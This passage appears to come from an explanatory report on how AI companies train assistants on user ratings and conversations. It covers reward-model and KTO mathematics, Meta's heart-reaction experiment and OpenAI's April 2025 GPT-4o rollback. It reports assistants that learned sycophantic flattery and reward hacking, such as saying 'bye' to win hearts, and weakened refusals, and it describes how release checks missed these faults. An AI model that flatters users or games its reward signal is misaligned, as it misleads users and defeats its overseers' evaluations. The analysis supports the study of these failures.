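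The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 describes how OpenAI used such feedback to reduce factual errors. The company collected real ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as not factual. It also collected more comparisons between replies, labeled to show which was better, and used them to train its reward models.

The report doesn't make clear how OpenAI used the flags. It might have treated each flag as a negative label, or it might have used the flags to find replies that were probably wrong and then paid people to compare them with better ones. In the second case, the forum reply would be correct that the thumbs weren't *directly* used for training. But the claim that they had no effect would still be false, because the flags would have determined which mistakes the reward models learned about.

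The GPT-4 report is old, and OpenAI may have changed its methods several times since, but in 2025 the company acknowledged that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update of GPT-4o. Researchers at Meta have published a method for training on the hearts that users give to replies. For these two companies, this is much stronger evidence than permission to train on ratings.

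The evidence for GitHub is less complete. The company wrote in 2026 that over the past year it had begun using interaction data from Microsoft's own employees, and that developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. However, GitHub doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other data, which includes the suggestions that developers accepted or modified. Since so few people press the thumbs, those suggestions probably supplied much more of the data than the ratings did.

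The policies of Anthropic and Google allow both companies to train on consumers' ratings, but don't show that their chat models have learned from them. For Microsoft's consumer Copilot, the evidence is the plan of August 2024 and a later statement about conversations. It would be surprising if none of these companies had ever tried training on ratings, given how little the data costs. This is a guess about incentives, and someone writing a report for a regulator or a customer should label it as one.

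### Project Lily

A company can also train on a conversation without using the user's rating of it. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, described how OpenAI does this. Cox had seen leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real users' prompts, which showed that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read what people had typed into ChatGPT.

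A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of replies ChatGPT generated for the prompt. The aim is to improve the replies ChatGPT gives to everyone.

Suppose the lilac question had gone to ChatGPT. A contractor might note from the user's question that they want to prune the shrub without losing its flowers, and then rate four new replies. The best one might recommend pruning just after the lilac blooms. OpenAI could use the contractor's ratings to train the model to prefer that reply, even if the original answer wasn't among the four and the contractor never learned that the user had pressed thumbs-down.

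Ouyang and colleagues divided the work in much the same way for InstructGPT. With this arrangement, training on a conversation can have the opposite effect from training on the user's rating of it. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises a weak business plan. According to Cox, the internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so a contractor who reads the same conversation ought to mark such praise down.

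Google also states openly that reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models' responses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who have switched the relevant setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first.

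The contractors on Project Lily don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that this model can miss some. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for in the past, which in some cases includes where the person may live.

Project Lily also shows how little a company's documents may tell its users. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that this isn't enough in Europe, citing a September 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court. Constantin reads the judgment as requiring a company to inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient couldn't identify them. If regulators enforce that duty, users should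 learn more about who receives their conversations, but they still wouldn't learn how those conversations were used in training.

Leaked documents helped here because, unlike the policies, they described the work step by step. But they describe how people produce the labels and don't show whether a thumbs-down makes OpenAI more likely to select a conversation for review, so Project Lily isn't evidence either way about whether users' ratings matter.

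### The weight of ratings and the fate of one

Even when a company has admitted training on ratings, an outsider usually can't find out how much weight it gives them. That weight can determine which replies the model learns to give, but neither the policies discussed here nor the GPT-4 report gives a figure for it.

Imagine two replies to the lilac question, each with a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and another for how likely users are to press thumbs-up. A curt, correct reply gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for likely approval. A charming, wrong one gets 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval and the rest goes to accuracy, then

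total score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval.

If ratings have a weight w of 0.1, the correct reply scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.36. If w is 0.6, the wrong reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. In both cases, the company could truthfully make the same public statement, that it trains on ratings alongside other signals.

A single rating is even harder to trace. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. These steps protect privacy, but they also make it harder for a user to ask later what happened to a particular thumbs-down. Unless their employer has blocked it, people can look up the feedback they have submitted about Copilot in Microsoft's office software, but this only confirms that the feedback arrived.

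You can't find out by watching the assistant either. If next year's model gives the right month for pruning lilacs, the thumbs-down may have helped. But the improvement could also have come from a contractor's preference for a better answer, or from more gardening text in the pretraining data.

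## How ratings are turned into training

If the AI company behind the garden-centre assistant decides to train on the complaint about the lilac, it has only one reply, labelled thumbs-down. But training a reward model usually requires two replies to the same question and a judgement of which is better.

The company could have a stronger model write the second reply, as Shi and colleagues did. It could also train a reward model on single labels, or train the assistant directly on them. Meta trained a reward model on hearts from users of its chatbot, used it to train new versions, and tested those versions on the public.

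### Pairs and single labels

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the chance that a person prefers reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

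loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a person chose "after it flowers" over "late winter". If the reward model scores them at 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them harder towards the right order. Adding 10 points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so anything that shifts both scores equally, such as a difficult question or an irritable customer, doesn't affect it.

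With a single label there is nothing to subtract. The reward model instead predicts the chance of a thumbs-up as σ(u), where u is its score for the reply. If s is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))].

For any label, one of the two terms is zero. The lilac reply has s = 0, so a reward model that gave it an 80% chance of a thumbs-up has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it a 10% chance has a loss of 0.11.

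A reward model can lower this loss by learning which *conversations* end in a thumbs-up, without learning much about which replies deserve one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had this problem with the AI characters that people can chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could do well by recognising the use. Reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation.

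Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single rated replies instead of pairs. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two replies than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

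This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each remaining label still came from an annotator choosing between two replies, so hard questions were no more likely than easy ones to produce a 0. A customer who presses thumbs-down has no second reply to compare with the first.

Labels with more than two grades help a little. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat into grades from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction), after discarding the neutral ones. Their loss adds three cross-entropy terms, for whether the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward model's score is 1 plus the sum of the three predicted probabilities.

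The larger of their two reward models, trained on 186,000 such examples, chose the better reply in 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test, while the best conventional model they compared reached 95.1%. It did better on the hard part of another test, in which the worse reply has the more attractive style, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the best conventional model. Reward models also did consistently better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

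### The training objective and the KL penalty

A reward model only scores replies. To change the assistant, reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt and y is a reply that the assistant writes to it during training.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, or a weighted sum of several scores.
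- π is the assistant in training, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to possible replies.
- π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of the assistant from before this stage.
- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over the assistant's own replies, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.
- β sets the price of moving away.

The second half is the KL penalty. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO* that without it, raising the reward might make the text worse in other ways, such as less grammatical. A reward model has learned from a limited range of replies, so its scores for very different ones are little better than guesses.

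For a given reward and β, a formula gives the best possible assistant. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model answers the lilac question with "late winter" 80% of the time and with the correct answer, "after it flowers", 20% of the time, and the reward model scores these replies 0 and 1. With β at 2, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 29%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β at 0.1 to over 99.9%.

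The penalty explains why the middle case stops at 65%. There, the average reward is 0.65 and the KL is 0.47, so the total is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.41. An assistant that always gave the right answer would get a reward of 1 but have a KL of 1.61, so its total would be 0.20, no better than with no training.

Customers might give more hearts to a friendly answer with the wrong month. The scores would then be swapped, and the same arithmetic would make the wrong answer more common. The KL penalty limits how far the assistant moves but doesn't affect whether it moves in a good direction.

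### Training directly on single labels with KTO

The formula for the best assistant also works backwards. If an assistant is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this cancellation to train an assistant on pairs without a separate reward model. It puts the expression above into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the assistant's own probabilities. DPO cannot use a single thumbs-down, because there is no second reply to cancel the term.

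Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, gets round this by comparing each reply with a reference point instead of a second reply. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and react more strongly to losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues define r for a reply as log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point z₀ is the KL between the assistant and the reference model. The losses are:

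- for a liked reply, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))];
- for a disliked reply, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))].

The two λs are weights that the developer sets. Training lowers the loss by raising r above the reference point z₀ for liked replies and pushing it below z₀ for disliked ones. If training changed the assistant's behaviour indiscriminately, z₀ would rise too and cancel the gain, so the assistant has to learn what the liked replies have in common. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same small batch.

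For the thumbs-down on "late winter", with both λs at 1, β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, the loss is 0.5 before training, when r is 0. The loss drops to 0.12 once r has fallen to −20. Because r adds up over the whole reply, a reply of 100 word fragments reaches −20 if each fragment becomes only 18% less likely. As r falls further, the loss curve flattens and the complaint has less and less effect.

The curve also flattens at the other end. If someone accidentally gives a thumbs-up to a kind of reply that thousands of others disliked, training will already have made that reply much less likely, so the mistaken rating will barely count. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noisy feedback, but acknowledge that KTO could also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. One such example might be a rating from a gardener who is right about lilacs when many other customers liked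 the wrong answer.

The weights compensate for unequal numbers of liked and disliked replies. The researchers recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of liked replies is 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of disliked replies. The garden-centre chain in the earlier example collected 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so with λ_U at 1 it would set λ_D between 2.5 and 3.75. This keeps the complaints from dominating the training, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who rate replies and people who don't.

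In its original tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, even though the researchers had broken the pairs up into single labels. KTO still beat DPO on Llama-7B when they discarded 90% of the liked replies and adjusted how much liked and disliked replies counted in training. In the test closest to a thumbs button, they kept only one reply per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO-trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained with DPO on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so it is safer to call this a draw.

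Equal performance with a quarter of the data is still a good result, and it means that a company with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't need to invent preference pairs. However, the labels came from research datasets. Ordinary customers' ratings are harder to use, and researchers have since run KTO in repeated rounds on simulated users to see what a model would learn from such ratings.

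### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues chose the single-label reward model for Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users could long-press a reply and react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to people coming back.

They checked the last point by comparing users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for things like the number of prompts. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts had the strongest positive link, so they became the signal.

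The link between hearts and staying is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have given more hearts. Ten percentage points is also a very large increase for a reaction that only about 0.1% of replies receive. If the share means hearts per reply, the largest increase in the experiment was 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

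The reward model was trained on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. At the natural rate, only 1,000 examples would have had a heart, and the model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%. Collecting those 100,000 hearts would take roughly 100 million replies.

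Raising the share of hearted replies in the training set changes what the scores mean. At 0.1%, the odds of a heart are 1 to 999. At 10% they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. Dividing a score's odds by 111 gives the real odds. A reply with a score of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1 in the training set and 1 to 111 in the real world, so its true chance of a heart is 1 in 112, or about 0.9%. The order of the replies stays the same, so the uncorrected scores still work for choosing the best of several, but they greatly overstate the chance of a heart.

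The label 0 is also vaguer than a thumbs-down, because it covers bad answers, good answers to people who never use hearts, and answers that nobody finished reading.

The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained with cross-entropy loss. Given two new replies, one that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

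Other automatic judges have a related weakness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into replies, then used the same model to repair the errors and to act as judge. When the model could repair an error unaided, it later picked the corrected version of another model's reply 87.7% of the time. When it had needed the user's complaint to make the repair, it picked the corrected version only 72.2% of the time. So a model used as a judge is more likely to miss the mistakes that companies most need users to point out.

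Before training on the scores, the team used ten earlier versions of the assistant to test whether the scores predicted users' reactions. They ran each version on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged its scores, and compared the average with the change in hearts when Meta had tried that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could use the score to screen new versions before release.

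None of those ten versions had been trained to raise the score. A version trained to raise it may score well for reasons that didn't apply to them, so we can't assume the 0.95 holds for that version.

The researchers started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and used three reward models. One scored helpfulness and another safety, both trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. The third scored how likely a reply was to get a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt the assistant wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the best score, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original model.

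Meta then gave the three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

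The main results are increases in hearts of 9.7% for the moderate version and 28% for the other. The 28% increase is a rise from 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies. The moderate version's increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

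Han and colleagues report the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them would make the drops look tiny. The differences between scores are more informative. If Meta reports the scores on their original scale, a gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that an annotator would prefer a typical baseline reply to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version. The loss of helpfulness is real but smaller than 16% suggests, and it is itself a reward model's estimate.

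The assistant mainly became more cheerful. Its replies had more exclamation marks and a more positive tone, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. This was probably because users who were happy with a conversation said thank you, the assistant said goodbye, and the users put a heart on that last message as they left. The goodbye was a sign that the conversation had gone well, but the reward model scored the individual reply, so saying goodbye raised the score whether or not the user wanted to leave.

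Some results were absurd. When one user returned to an earlier conversation with a greeting, the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. When another typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye and repeated it after each further message. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But most of the 28% increase in hearts must have come from something other than the goodbyes, probably the warmer tone. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2.1% more of its replies. Even if each added "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, that would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million.

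The KL penalty was on throughout but did little to prevent the rise in goodbyes. If the rise from 0.72% to 2.8% is spread evenly over all prompts, it adds only about 0.02 to the KL, compared with 0.47 for the improvement in the lilac example. The reference model already said "bye" now and then, so saying it more often added little to the penalty. Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying different weights. They also suggest counting the heart score only when a reply scores high on helpfulness, but they did not test that.

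Nie and colleagues found the same bias in thumbs-up ratings for Meta's AI characters. Users tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also rated final answers but skipped clarifying questions, so a reward model trained on the ratings favoured long answers over asking first. With such a reward model, the garden centre's assistant would give pruning advice without first asking which shrub the customer has.

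Few people put a heart on a refusal, even a correct one, so the heart model gave valid refusals low scores. Training on it alone would have made the assistant more willing to comply with harmful requests. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped only marginally, and they ended up relying on the separate safety reward. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions.

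Peng and colleagues had more success with typed complaints. They used a language model to find users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels out of some 186,000. On a test where refusing was the right choice, their smaller reward model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, where the model should have preferred the helpful reply, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction would also be difficult to repeat with hearts, because 99.9% of replies don't get one, so a missing heart doesn't identify a user who objected to a refusal the way a typed complaint does.

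### Newer methods that learn from deployed conversations

Meta's work on its AI characters relied on user reactions more cautiously than the heart experiment did. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, but decided that these predictions were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. They based the main reward on annotators' choices between pairs of replies instead.

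They reserved two of the predictions, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, for a milder method called rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to a real user's prompt, the scores help pick the best one, and supervised fine-tuning trains the assistant to imitate it. Because the assistant learns from replies a model has already written, it has less opportunity to find increasingly strange ways of raising the score.

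One of the team's failures shows how a company can notice a problem before users do. For the twelfth version of the characters' model, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

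Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use, by up to 19.4% per active user, which shows that the method can raise the measure it targets. People may use a companion more without being better off, and the tests didn't measure whether they were.

In other products, users correct the output themselves, which provides more information than any rating. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the Chinese company Tencent that suggests code as programmers type. The software records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. A language model trims this to a sensible length for a suggestion, and the tool is trained to produce the trimmed version directly. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

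Training on users' corrections avoids most of the problems with hearts. A finished piece of code shows what the answer should have been, and its author has a reason to get it right. But this works only if users correct the assistant's work where the software can record the changes. The garden centre's software can't record how a customer prunes the lilac at home.

Where there is only conversation, some systems combine a score with a correction. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads each reply together with the user's next message and votes several times on whether the reply was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then checks how the assistant's own probabilities would change if it had known the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with the user's whole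 message. The training loss is a weighted sum:

loss = w₁ × (loss from the votes) + w₂ × (loss from the hints).

Votes are available for nearly every turn but carry little information, while hints are rarer but can show which words to change. A comment such as "You should have checked the file first" provides both a vote and a hint. The assistant stays in use during training and receives updated weights at intervals. In simulations with users from different professions, it adapted to their preferences in about ten sessions.

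*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found similar evidence that the two kinds of feedback improve different things. Reinforcement learning on what shoppers did mainly improved the assistant's recommendations, while training on their objections mainly improved how it handled objections.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried their method on one user at a time. They simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries and had a model learn from the user's replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and this rose to more than 95% after 200 exchanges. When the simulated user's preference changed to long, formal summaries, the model dropped the old style and learned the new one.

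Real customers would probably take longer to learn from than simulated users, who state their wishes consistently, as real people often don't. Jin and colleagues trained on real conversations, but from a fixed collection. They expect a continually updated model to gain much more, but this is still a prediction. Learning quickly from each user also has a risk, since the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can't by itself distinguish a customer who is correcting the assistant from one who is patiently training it to break its rules.

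## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta tested the assistants it had trained on heart reactions with a sample of its users, but OpenAI released a model trained partly on thumbs ratings to everyone on ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the model within days because it flattered users, then publicly explained what it thought had gone wrong. That explanation makes this the best-documented case of ratings changing a mass-market assistant.

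GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and updated it several times since. Each update combined many small changes to the later stages of training, which the company often tested individually first. OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

Complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that someone mocked the new version by asking ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

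OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared to withdraw the model. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

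### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In its second, more specific post, OpenAI said the update had included changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what the primary signal measures.

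An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could do this. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The primary signal scores the honest reply 3 points higher. The new thumbs signal adds 2 points to the flattering reply, and some other change to the training adds another 2. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 1 point, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 1.

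If the reference model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, the formula for the best possible assistant gives a flattery rate of 5% before the update, 27% with one of the changes and 73% with both. The primary signal still contributes its full 3 points, but with both changes the other signals outweigh it. A test for flattery would easily have detected the rise from 5% to 27% with only one change.

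In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part", so it did not blame the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It said the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI also said the thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

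Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals or the results of an ablation, in which a developer retrains the model without one change and compares the two versions. Retraining the update without the thumbs signal would have shown how much of the flattery came from that signal.

It is also unclear how new the signal was. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs data this way before, after collecting it for years. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI describes teaching its models with thumbs ratings as a normal part of its work. The company may have used ratings in some other way before April, or it may have added a second signal to an existing one.

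Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that teams examined the update's components and traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's explanation but omits its caution, and they give no figures.

However, the thumbs signal can't be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. That month, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the version anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

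So the April changes probably strengthened an existing tendency, which may have built up over earlier updates if OpenAI kept releasing whichever candidate users liked best.

### Why the checks missed it

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so the difficulty of writing one doesn't explain the gap.

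The tests OpenAI did run measured other things. Its offline evaluations, which ran the model on a fixed set of prompts, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, rather than harm users might suffer when ChatGPT confirms their foolish decisions.

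The A/B test clearly favored the wrong version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions, picked a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tried them on some users. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it each day. Return visits had by then become an important measure of success for the team that ran ChatGPT.

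The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which employees spend time talking to each new model and judge it. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about its tone and style. The employees who spoke to the Times described a clearer warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user, and three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

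In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because the numbers were good. But ignoring vague unease is easier to excuse than ignoring a warning about the problem that followed. The Slack messages would show which of the two OpenAI ignored.

User approval therefore influenced both the model's training, through the thumbs signal, and OpenAI's decision to release the update, through the A/B test. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a fault that the training had introduced. If the garden-centre chain trained its assistant on thumbs ratings and got one that praised every customer's planting plan, an A/B test that counted those ratings would show an improvement.

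Counting return visits as well doesn't solve this, because people may come back for the praise. An independent check would have had to measure something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model tells people when their plans are bad.

The testers liked a version that the public ridiculed, perhaps partly because a short test mostly captures first reactions. A compliment that is pleasant once can be tiresome by the twentieth reply. It may also have mattered that testers reacted alone, whereas people on social media compared their conversations and saw that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too. Or most users may have kept liking HH. Neither the loudest critics nor the people who press the thumbs buttons are a random sample of users, and OpenAI hasn't said how ratings changed over that weekend.

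Updates of this kind are also hard to predict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI had earlier called them an "artisanal, multi-person effort" and said it lacked good research methods for systematically tracking subtle improvements.

### The promises and what came of them

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
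- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction;
- include sycophancy in its release tests;
- let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the A/B test looked good;
- take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations;
- let users choose between several personalities.

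The clearest result came in August 2025 with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy, on conversations like those in real use, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI had concluded that system prompt changes, though easy to make, have less effect than further training.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Both comparisons use the GPT-4o of that summer, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so the model people used after the rollback still had plenty of room for improvement.

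A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on a similar test, even if it has partly learned what the scorer overlooks. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from a random sample of real replies, but OpenAI reported only the relative drop, not how common sycophantic replies were before. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, argues that training against visible flattery could eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, though it still counts the change as a large improvement in the short term.

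OpenAI kept learning from users. ChatGPT with GPT-5 included a router, a program that sends each message to either the fast model or the reasoning model. According to the system card, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred its responses, and whether answers were correct. The router can't write a flattering reply, but it could learn to send more messages to the model users prefer.

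Some users disliked the less flattering assistant. After complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question". In the announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's user forum, OpenAI called the changes subtle and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. It had therefore kept two of its promises, to announce small updates and to test for sycophancy. The user who started the thread still complained that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before.

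OpenAI later tested its models for more than flattery. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The company also created new tests for emotional reliance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

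The same system card describes alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced these tests because Astra was so capable of cyberattacks and of acting on its own. Although they resemble the promise to let bad behaviour block a release, they aren't evidence that a flattering personality would now stop a launch.

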